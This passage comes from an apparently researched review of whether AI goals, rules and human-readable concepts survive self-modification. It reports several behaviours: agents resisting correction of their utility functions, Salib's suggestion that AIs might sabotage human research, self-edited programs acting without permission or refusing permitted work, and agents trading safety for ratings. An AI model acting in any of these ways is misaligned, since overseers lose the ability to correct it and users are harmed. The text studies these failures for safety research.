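for each history h that actually occurs. Q₁ is the value according to the original utility function, so the later policy always picks an action as good as the original policy's. The proof works one step at a time. Suppose the agent installed a policy that would act worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation some probability, so this policy would have a lower expected value than the original one. The agent could have kept the original, and so its choice was not optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

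Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well. Their finding that the other two kinds can fail completely is more informative, since a designer could easily build either. An agent that learns from rewards and maximises whatever score it has at each step is close to the hedonistic kind. Omohundro's conclusion therefore holds only if the agent foresees the effects of its changes and judges them by its current goal, which intelligence alone doesn't guarantee.

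The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do and can make any modification at any time, so the agent never faces a bundle like the one with the magazines. The theorem doesn't cover tampering with the agent's inputs. A realistic chess agent would keep its utility function but might still reprogram the chessboard to report wins.

### The Löbian obstacle

A realistic agent has to assess its successor, but it cannot work out in advance everything a much better successor will decide. A club chess player similarly cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, though she can predict who will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff argued in 2013 that trust in a successor must therefore rest on abstract reasoning about its properties. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call this the Vingean principle in *Understanding Trust*. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied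 the same problem in 2015 under the name Vingean reflection.

Abstract reasoning runs into trouble when an agent demands proof:

1. Agent A acts only if it can prove that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build B, a faster agent with the same rule and the same axioms.
2. A cannot list B's future actions, so it reasons in general terms: B will do something only after proving it safe, and therefore whatever B does will be safe.
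3. This inference assumes that whatever B proves is true. Because A and B share their axioms, A would have to prove that its own proofs can be relied on.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, stands in the way. It concerns any statement φ and any proof system of the usual kind. If the system can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true", it can already prove φ. Now let φ be "0 = 1". A system that trusted all its own proofs could prove that 0 = 1, which would make it useless.
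5. A can get round this by choosing a successor with weaker axioms, which A's stronger axioms can show to be sound. But that successor would need a still weaker one, and the agents would lose reasoning power with each generation.

Some replies to this problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, keep the demand for proof. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify the next and reasoning power never falls below a set level. It also suggests restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and proposes two new logics that avoid this.

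Other replies give up certainty. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses estimators that weigh informal arguments and revise their conclusions when new arguments appear. If such an estimator learns that a good argument for a claim exists, it might reasonably become more confident in the claim without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this kind of self-trust.

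Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an agent would not choose to modify itself. They use updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. If the agent chooses its entire policy at once, and payoffs depend only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. They find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation determines the whole policy and no version of the agent has to trust another.

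A more realistic agent decides one situation at a time, but it can then fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, after which someone erases its memory of the choice and asks it to choose again. It knows it will get $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for one of each. If it expects to press red the other time, it should press red this time too, and it ends up with $5. Such an agent would gain by changing how it makes decisions. Demski and colleagues prove that the agent has no reason to modify itself if such coordination failures don't arise, but they call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and describe their results as sketches.

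The Löbian obstacle does not show that goals will change. An agent that required proof might refuse to build a successor. An agent that accepted high confidence could proceed, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does based on benchmark scores, but some of its changes might be mistakes. Uncorrected mistakes would accumulate over many changes.

### When the world model changes

Even an agent with a perfectly reliable successor can face an ontological crisis, in which its goal refers to things missing from its new model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms.

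Goals defined only in terms of the agent's inputs avoid this problem, because the inputs stay the same when the agent's model of the world changes. De Blanc considers such goals unsatisfactory, since builders care about the outside world and the agent might manipulate the signal that represents it. Everitt and colleagues define utility over histories of actions and inputs, so their theorem does not show what happens to a goal about the outside world when the agent's model changes.

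De Blanc's proposal is to map each state of the new model to states of the old one and reuse the old utilities. The map φ gives every new state s a set of probabilities over the old states o, and the new utility is the weighted average:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

To find a good φ, de Blanc also needs a second map, from old states back to new ones. With both maps, a computer can translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the prediction back. If the maps are good, the result is close to the new model's own prediction. De Blanc makes the same comparison in the other direction, and also compares the two models' predictions of the agent's sensor readings. His program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

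He tests this on an agent in a corridor that it believes to be four squares long. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten searches gave this map:

| New square | Corresponding old square |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
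| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about a half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The fifth square therefore has utility 1 and the others have 0, so the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

If the agent's goal had been to stand on the third square, the same map would give the five new squares utilities of 0, 0, about 0.5, 1 and 0, so the agent would go to the fourth. That square is next to the right end, as the old third square was, but it isn't third from the left. Both descriptions fit the same square in the old corridor, so the original goal didn't determine which one the programmer meant. An agent that wanted to keep its goal would still have to choose between them, and it could choose wrongly.

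De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and would take too much computation for large ones. The search also found several different solutions that it could not improve by small adjustments, so two copies of an agent might translate the same goal differently.

### Systems without a stable utility function

These arguments depend on the agent having a utility function to preserve, and present language models may not have a stable one. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tested four well-known models on matching value conflicts, both in multiple-choice questions and as agents acting in a simulated environment. The same model often showed very different priorities in the two settings. If a model's values depend this much on the setting, it is unclear which of them a self-modifying version would protect.

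Omohundro would probably answer that self-improvement makes preferences consistent, since an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. Larger language models do make more coherent choices between outcomes. But a model can be consistent within one setting and still have different preferences in another. Even if a system settles on a single utility function, his argument gives no reason to expect the one its developers intended. Its goals could also change considerably before it became coherent enough to defend them.

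### Changes that damage learning

A realistic agent must also predict the effects of its changes, which it can do only while it can still learn from evidence. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows how a series of apparently useful changes could undermine its ability to learn.

Their result concerns capacity, or how many different patterns a family of rules can fit. They measure it by VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, one family of spam filters might reject any email with more than a certain number of links. Depending on the cut-off, such a filter can accept or reject a single email. But given two emails, no cut-off rejects the one with fewer links and accepts the one with more, so the VC dimension is 1. A family with a VC dimension of a million could match any verdicts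 on some set of a million emails, so a perfect match on that set would be no evidence that the filter will judge the next email correctly.

Wang and colleagues prove that reliable learning survives self-modification if and only if

sup VC(H′) < ∞

where H′ ranges over all the families of rules that the agent could reach through its modifications. In words, one finite limit must hold for all of them. "Reliable" has a strict meaning in this result. Whatever the source of the data, some number of examples fixed in advance must be enough to make the learned rule probably close to the best available.

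An agent can break this condition even if it makes only changes that it has proved will raise its utility. Suppose its utility rewards a good fit to the data it already has, plus a small bonus for capacity. If it can always find an edit that fits the data and adds capacity, it can always prove an immediate gain, and its capacity grows without limit. Wang and colleagues note that the danger remains without the bonus unless something caps capacity.

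One proposal is that a self-modifying agent should accept a change only if it passes two tests. The agent's new rule must stay within a fixed limit on capacity, and its error on separate validation data must be lower by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for sampling error and τ is the required real improvement. With ε = 2 percentage points and τ = 1, the measured error would have to fall by at least 5 points, for example from 20% to 15%. With high probability, the true error then falls by at least 1 point. In simulations of this proposal, agents that applied the tests made a few early changes and then stopped, while agents that didn't apply them kept making changes and got worse on new data.

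The theorem is about a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, and a system can lose that guarantee and still learn well in practice. Large neural networks often have enough capacity to memorise their training data but still do well on new examples. The analysis also assumes independent examples from an unchanging source and studies one kind of modification at a time. But it identifies a failure that Omohundro's argument leaves out, which is that an agent could keep its utility function unchanged and become unable to tell which actions serve it.

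### Salib's argument against self-improvement

If goals are hard to preserve, an agent that cares about them may decide not to improve itself. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AI systems would have the same reason as people to fear more capable AI.

He imagines an AI that receives rewards during training for making paper clips. It makes them by bending metal and comes to value the bending itself. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor is better by the programmed objective, but it competes for the metal its creator wants to bend. The creator can copy the programmed objective because it is readable code, but its learned goals are spread over billions of weights that it can't interpret.

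Salib supports this with an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. During training, chests always outnumbered keys. When researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, because it had learned to value the keys themselves.

He also considers less drastic improvements. An AI could make exact copies of itself, but if its goal is to maximise the amount of metal it personally bends, each copy is a rival. Faster hardware would be safer, though a mind running many times faster might develop different priorities.

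Whether an AI pauses depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, recognise the danger, and give a successor its own goals. Of the six possible orders, the three that lead to a pause are those where the AI recognises the danger before it can control its successor's goals. Salib thinks the most likely order is recognising the danger, then self-improvement, then control, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance machine learning, and nobody has solved the control problem. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide.

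*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Competition could also prove Salib's prediction wrong. If many AIs exist, those that worry least about keeping their goals will improve first, and cautious ones may feel forced to follow. Salib replies that AIs might cooperate better than people do, for instance by showing one another their code. They might even sabotage human research to prevent dangerous rivals from emerging.

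Claude already does much of the engineering for its successors, so any such reluctance has not stopped the work. But this is a poor test of Salib's prediction, which is about AIs that act on their own, because people set Claude's aims.

If Salib is right, an agent's goals survive either because it can preserve them when it modifies itself or because it refuses to modify itself. This protection fails if the agent alters its goals by mistake and doesn't notice. In a shorter version of the argument, Salib points out that a successor with altered goals would want to keep them. He doubts that an AI could stop just before such a change unless it had solved interpretability and could monitor the relevant weights.

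### Keeping a goal while becoming unreadable

Even if all these difficulties were solved and an agent preserved its goal exactly, people might still lose the ability to understand the agent. Under Everitt and colleagues' theorem, later policies must choose equally good actions, but they can calculate those actions in any way. An agent could rewrite its program as dense machine code that runs faster and behaves identically, and the change would be harmless by the theorem's standard.

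An agent might have the goal of keeping a river below four metres at a town bridge. It starts with a model of water flow that engineers can check. After many revisions, it uses its own model, whose variables match nothing in a textbook. Engineers can still state the goal and read the gauge at the bridge, but they may be unable to explain why the agent opened an upstream sluice on a dry day, or to predict whether it will flood a farm to protect the town.

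Omohundro's agent has a reason to understand itself and to write its goals down in a form its later versions can understand. It has a reason to remain readable to people only if its goal requires that or human understanding is useful to it. Even the written goal could become unreadable to people. If de Blanc's corridor were a model with ten million unlabelled states, the translated goal would be a list of ten million numbers, and a person reading it would not know what the agent was trying to do, even if every number were correct.

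Preserving the goal can also make mistakes harder to correct. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist attempts to change its utility function, even if the designers specified the function wrongly. If the designers also can't interpret the agent's workings, they may not discover the error until they see its effects.

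## The case that human and machine concepts stay shared or can be taught

The engineers at the river could still follow the agent's rewritten model if its variables matched quantities that hydrologists already use, or if somebody could teach them the new ones. People often confuse the claim that concepts stay shared with the claim that new ones can be taught, but the two need different evidence. A self-modifying system remains understandable without special effort if its concepts stay shared. Otherwise somebody has to find the new concepts, teach them, check that the engineers have understood them, and repeat this after each change.

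### Natural abstraction

An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail. The temperature of a gas, for example, summarises the motion of its molecules, and someone who only wants to know whether the tank will burst can ignore the individual molecules. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of John Wentworth's research, describes his natural abstraction hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. The hypothesis also requires those abstractions to be the ones people use in everyday thought. If the hypothesis is true, even a very powerful AI would think in concepts that people can understand, according to AISafety.info's *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis*.

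Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when such a translation is guaranteed. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they will observe but may explain it using different latent variables, which are quantities an agent infers and never sees directly. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* uses the bias of a loaded die as an example. Suppose Alice and a neural network both see two batches of rolls from the same die. Its bias has two useful properties:

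- Once someone knows the bias, the first batch is no further help in predicting the second.
- Either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias.

In the exact case, the proof is short. Let A be Alice's variable, which she can calculate from either batch. Let B be a pattern in the network with the first property, which means the two batches are independent given B. Then, given B, anything calculated from the first batch is independent of anything calculated from the second. But A comes out the same from both, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. So A is fixed given B, and anyone who knows B can work out A. If the network can also calculate B from either batch, the translation works in both directions.

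If a die lands on six 30% of the time, each batch of 1,000 rolls gives that figure to within about 3 percentage points. With one roll per batch, the guarantee disappears because each batch shows almost nothing about the figure. Some important facts are like the single roll. For example, a fault that shows up in only one sensor of a chemical plant matters a great deal to the operators, but nobody can infer it from the other sensors.

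Wentworth and Lorell show that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee a translation. A concept that doesn't meet their conditions might still be translatable, but this isn't guaranteed. The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is harder to accept for a system that has improved itself past human level, because it predicts things that people don't. *Natural Abstractions* also criticises the research programme's progress, its methods and its relevance to alignment. Finally, a system could share human concepts without sharing human goals.

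### The Platonic hypothesis after calibration

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the related claim that networks with different data and objectives "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, 2026). Researchers can test this claim on existing networks. The name comes from Plato's idea that the things people see are shadows of a deeper reality. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, a photograph and a sentence are both partial views of the same world, so models of images and models of text should come to resemble each other as they get larger and better.

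To test this, researchers run photographs through a vision model and their captions through a language model, then compare the activations. One measure, neighbour overlap, is the share of an item's nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. If a captioned photograph of a ferry has ten nearest neighbours in each model and six are the same, the overlap is 60%. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items. On both kinds of measure, larger models seemed more similar to each other.

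Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models would score higher on similarity measures even if they had nothing in common, partly because wider networks have more activations per layer, which leaves more room for chance correlations. On the common measure that compares the whole arrangement of examples, doubling the width roughly doubles the score of two unrelated networks, as long as the width is well below the number of examples. Neighbour overlap is affected much less. With 1,001 items, two unrelated networks share on average 1% of an item's ten nearest neighbours by chance, whatever their width.

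Deeper networks can also appear more similar by chance. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 possible pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, and the highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so they no longer match the photographs, then recalculating the score. They repeat this many times to see how high the score gets by chance. They count a real score only if it exceeds nearly all of the shuffled ones. When a study reports the best pair of layers, they also pick the best pair after each shuffle.

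After this correction, the convergence in measures of the whole arrangement largely disappeared. Vision and language models still overlapped in which items were neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours no longer matched. Gröger and colleagues call their more modest claim, that networks converge on which items are neighbours, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Later work supports the modest version. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compared 204 pairs of models and varied how closely two models had to agree on how similar two items are. Larger vision models generally aligned better under a loose standard, but under a strict one the corrected agreement fell substantially and size made less difference. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible standards of agreement by strength. It points out that the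 Platonic claim is about very strong agreement, while the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the weak end.

Even perfect neighbour overlap would not establish what a model represents. Suppose a pattern is active for horses and also for cows at dusk. It might represent horses and be mistakenly active for the cows, or it might correctly represent "horse, or cow at dusk". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity measures behind the Platonic hypothesis cannot solve it. A stronger test would be to examine how the model uses the pattern in a task.

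Pierucci and colleagues note that two models could converge on the same distinction while people had no adequate description of it. For instance, two weather models might both separate clouds into types that no meteorologist recognises. Convergence would make such a distinction more persistent, because a successor trained from scratch would probably learn it too. The hypothesis requires agreement between models and people, which comparing models with one another doesn't measure.

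### Concepts inherited from human text

Language models have a more direct reason to share human concepts, since they learn from what people wrote. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested whether they do with a reverse dictionary task. They gave a model one or more descriptions with the matching words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. Llama 3 70B gave the exact word about 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24.

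Xu and colleagues also checked whether the model was merely copying. They paired a description with a false label, such as a random string, and then asked about the same description. Given only that pair, the model repeated the false label. As they added correct pairs for other concepts, it shifted to the right word, which suggests that it placed the description among related concepts.

The model's arrangement of concepts also resembled the human one. Similarities calculated from its activations correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of how alike two concepts are, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. When people picked the odd one out from pictures of three objects, the model's activations predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Models that did well at the reverse dictionary had similar arrangements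 to one another, while those that did badly differed in various ways.

These results are good evidence that language models acquire many everyday human concepts. But every question had a human word as its answer, so the experiment measured how many human concepts the models had learned and could not have detected any others.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea of inheritance from concepts to character. During pre-training, a model learns to predict text, and in doing so learns to simulate the people and fictional characters in it. Post-training, which makes the model a useful assistant, then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this account, people can predict much of what an AI assistant does by asking what sort of character it is playing.

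The account explains why models trained only to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people, and why this didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Someone who slips flaws into a program unasked is probably malicious or careless, whereas someone who does so on request is only following instructions, and the model seems to have generalised accordingly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) compared a model's activations before and after such training and found that a "toxic persona" feature controlled the effect most strongly. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's behaviour.

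These results are encouraging for self-modifying systems in one respect. An apparently technical change to the weights altered the model's character in a way nobody intended, but people could recognise and name the new character. Post-training also seems to mostly reuse existing concepts, since sparse autoencoders trained on a model before post-training usually still work afterwards.

Marks and colleagues don't know how complete the account is. At one extreme, the underlying network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, the network has its own inscrutable aims and plays the Assistant to serve them, in which case a description of the character would leave out those aims.

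### Training without human data

Both kinds of inheritance depend on human text, so they would weaken if, as Pope warns, models trained more and more on their own text. Automatic rewards could have a similar effect. For example, testing whether code works doesn't measure whether the solution uses human concepts. The evidence that post-training reuses old concepts comes from models that began with human text, so it doesn't show what a successor that began without it would learn.

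AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned entirely by playing against itself, and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) showed that many human chess concepts could still be read from its activations. This favours natural abstraction over inheritance from humans as the explanation, at least for chess, since a concept such as king safety is useful to any player trying to win.

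That explanation applies only to concepts that the task makes useful. A system rewarded for working code would gain little from distinguishing a joke from an insult. Many of the concepts people use to say what they want from a machine, such as fairness, privacy or good taste, depend on facts about people. These concepts seem the most likely to fade if training uses less human data.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, reject the idea that larger models will automatically close the gap between human and machine concepts. They accept that the overlap may have seemed to grow as machines approached human ability, but they expect the gap to widen again once machines surpass people, because the machines will then rely on knowledge that people lack. Their argument doesn't show how much of that knowledge would be new concepts rather than faster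 calculation with old ones. It shifts the question from whether people already share a machine's concepts to whether they can learn them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture about human understanding, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, requires only that people can learn them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The most direct evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts also comes from AlphaZero. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts that the program used but people did not, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

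To check whether AlphaZero had anything new to teach, they first fed it positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions its activations covered for each set. In one late layer, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games, about 5% fewer. The positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied, so the extra directions may reflect ideas that human games lack, although a direction is only a rough stand-in for a concept.

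The search for concepts then had four steps.

1. Schut and colleagues collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Whatever separates the two versions is something the program learned late, so it is less likely to be basic.
2. AlphaZero picks a move by playing out possible continuations. For each position, the researchers took its preferred continuation and several worse ones. They looked for a small set of weights on the activations whose weighted sum was higher at every step of the preferred continuation, or lower if the plan was to avoid something. Each such set of weights was a candidate concept.
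3. They tested whether another AI could learn the candidate. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test positions. It practised on positions that illustrated the concept, and the researchers then tested it on new ones. Students improved more with these positions than with random ones from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
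4. They tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each candidate from the main directions in human games and from those in AlphaZero's games. A candidate passed only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the better match. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates survived.

The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They solved four puzzles per concept, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

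| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If every puzzle were an independent trial, a difference in totals as large as this one would arise by chance two or three times in a hundred, but puzzles on the same concept by the same player are not independent. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. Unless they calculated it some other way, that error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this average and this mix of rises and falls would give at least 0.3. Even with an error of 0.3, a gain of 0.85 would be hard to attribute to chance alone.

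The cause of the gain is less clear. The AI students had a comparison group that practised on random positions, but the grandmasters had no comparison group. Studying a dozen surprising AlphaZero moves might teach a player to look for surprising moves in general, without conveying any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players of this standard look for unusual ideas anyway. They describe the study as a proof of concept. A larger study could give half the players puzzles from a different concept and test everyone on the same positions.

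One grandmaster apparently became better at applying an AlphaZero concept that neither the player nor the researchers could define. In one of the concept's puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the enemy king, which later makes it worthwhile to give up the queen for two lesser pieces. In another, it prepares to advance a pawn that shelters its own king. The grandmaster called one of these ideas "not natural", and the player's score on the concept rose from 0 to 2 out of 4. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common for AlphaZero.

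### New words and models as teachers

Hewitt and colleagues propose naming such concepts. For example, researchers once found a single activation in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would call the concept it tracks "sentiment_M", with M for machine, to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. They think a good new word is general enough to reuse and precise enough to be informative.

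They also show how to add a word to a model. Each word enters a language model as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers invent a word and adjust its embedding, without changing the model's weights, until prompts containing the word produce the intended kind of response. They did this for the human concepts of length and variety, which gave users control over both. They also made a word, "good_M", for the model's own concept of a good answer, so that people could use it in prompts and study the results.

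One objection is that existing words are enough if the description is long enough. English has no single everyday words for the two blues that Russian speakers call *goluboy* and *siniy*, but "lighter blue" and "darker blue" distinguish them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description may always be possible, but reply that people could hardly think about houses if they had to define one each time, and could not easily form words such as "houseboat". This is an argument about convenience, so it bears on legibility more than on translatability. Hewitt and colleagues also accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. An embedding also fits only one particular model. A change to the weights might slightly alter what the word means, and the word wouldn't work at all in a successor with a different arrangement of weights.

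Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest that the model should do the teaching. In what they call agentic interpretability, a model talks with a person, works out what they do and don't understand, and uses this to help them understand the model. They imagine a chess model that notices a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, and sets puzzles to match. They also imagine a model that has studied a project's whole history of code changes, experiments and failures, and helps its developers keep up with each new version.

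The method needs a cooperative teacher. Kim and colleagues say it may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and that methods which examine the internals directly may suit high-stakes uses better. Researchers could combine the two by altering a model's activations while it explains itself, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery, and checking whether its explanations fit the changes.

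A pleasant conversation can make someone wrongly think they have understood, so the lesson needs a test. The obvious test is whether the person can predict how the concept applies to new examples. For good_M, a researcher could show someone 40 new answers and ask which the model would rate as good. Suppose a person gets 31 right after the lesson. If people who haven't had the lesson get 30 by relying on the ordinary meaning of "good", the lesson has added almost nothing. If they get 22, it has taught something that the ordinary meaning doesn't cover. Someone other than the model should choose the examples, since a deceptive teacher could pick ones that fit a false account.

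### Keeping pace with a changing system

Passing this test once shows that a person understood one version, but teaching has to keep up as a self-modifying system changes. Suppose a system uses 1,000 concepts that people didn't start with, each new version replaces 5% of them at random, and people can learn ten between versions. The number of current concepts that people know levels off at 200, a fifth of the total, because each new version then replaces ten of the concepts they know, as many as they learn. If new versions come ten times as often, people learn only one concept per version and the number levels off at 20. If each version replaces only 1%, people who learn ten per version can eventually catch up completely.

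These figures are invented, but they show that the rate of replacement matters as much as the speed of teaching. The chess study gives some idea of how well people learn machine concepts. Some of the best players in the world studied three or four concepts each, in a game they had played since childhood, and still missed about half of the new puzzles, even though AlphaZero did not change during the study. Better teachers would help, and people may need only the concepts that matter for safety, if they can identify them.

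In the chess study, grandmasters were shown only concepts that the AI student could learn, so the 8 successes out of 13 give no estimate of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The 97.6% figure doesn't measure how many people couldn't learn either, because many of the original candidates were familiar ideas or applied to a single position. The student was also a version of AlphaZero, so it might easily learn some concepts that people can't. If researchers kept the rejected candidates and sorted them by the reason for rejection, they could see whether the unteachable share was growing from one version of a system to the next.

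## Do goals and rules survive modification in tested systems?

Everitt and colleagues' theorem predicts that a realistic agent will keep its goal, while the accumulation model predicts drift wherever correction is weak or biased. Since 2025, researchers have followed working agents through between three rounds of change and 200 steps of training. They counted behaviour that a goal or rule should produce, such as refusing to write malicious code. In most of these experiments, only the text or code around the model changed, not its weights.

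### Why failures persist in self-edited programs

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the Darwin Gödel Machine team) studies programs that must have permission before they act. The first version, called the founder, is correct. In each generation, a language model with fixed weights writes two new versions, for example to make the program use fewer resources. Tests then determine which of the three versions runs next. Separate logs record what each program did, so a program can't pass by refusing every request.

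The founder program checks permission at every request. An edited version might save the answer and check again only when the user's access token gets a new version number, which uses less computation and passes all the tests. Suppose the service later lets one user delegate permission to another. If the first user then loses permission, the second user's token keeps its old version number, and the edited program keeps acting on the saved answer even though the permission is gone.

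The researchers introduced changes like this after four generations in 72 separate histories. In 22 of the 24 histories with GPT-5.6 Sol as editor, the current program then acted without permission. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The founder also stayed correct in every case. The failing programs still behaved as they had before, but they relied on an assumption that was no longer true.

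Such failures were easy to repair, yet some persisted for dozens of generations, partly because selection relied on out-of-date scores. In 48 further histories, the researchers used selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and from OpenEvolve, a similar open-source system. Selection by the old scores kept the same 22 unsafe programs in use up to iteration 100, although each program's archive also contained a correct one. In a matched comparison after 60 edits, none of the 48 programs selected with updated scores was unsafe on the original tests. On new combinations of events, 3 were unsafe, compared with 25 under the old scores.

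Failures also persisted when the current program and both new versions failed the tests, because a common rule in that situation is to keep the current program. This happened in 14 cases with GPT-5.6 Sol or Sonnet 4.5 as editor. In all 14, keeping the current program left it unsafe, while putting the founder back restored safety.

Recovery also depended on which version the editor worked from. Zhang and colleagues took 42 failed programs and had the editors that produced them try to repair them. After six generations, 14 programs were still unsafe when the editors worked from the failed program, compared with one when they worked from the founder. The difference was largest for Qwen3 Coder, while Devstral 2 repaired its programs either way.

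Systems that ran the full tests at every generation, or went back to an older version that passed the current tests, kept the improvements and still ended with correct programs. These programs cost over 43% less to run on average, not counting the cost of testing.

These results depend on a correct founder, a permission rule that people wrote down, and tests that judge it accurately. A developer who wants to know whether an agent still means the same thing by "harm" has no comparable test. The editing models also never changed, so the study can't show what happens when they drift along with the program.

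### How experience changes a frozen model's behaviour

Rules a model learns in training can weaken without any change to its weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this to 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. Telling it to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the rate only to 66.9%. The comparison agent had no memory, so some of the drop might have come from the longer prompt rather than the strategies.

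They also tested AFlow, a program that rearranges the steps an agent follows. After 20 iterations on ordinary programming problems, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new procedure took only a minute to read and looked innocuous, since it just made three attempts and combined them. But the combining step could favour the most detailed answer, and a detailed answer to a harmful request can do more damage than a vague one.

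The change can also be sudden. A simulated customer service agent behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it came to associate refunds with good ratings. Each safety measurement used only ten test questions. In a related test with hand-written memories, several leading models put past ratings ahead of the interests of users or the business in more than 60% of cases. None did so without the memories, which suggests that deleting them would have reversed the change.

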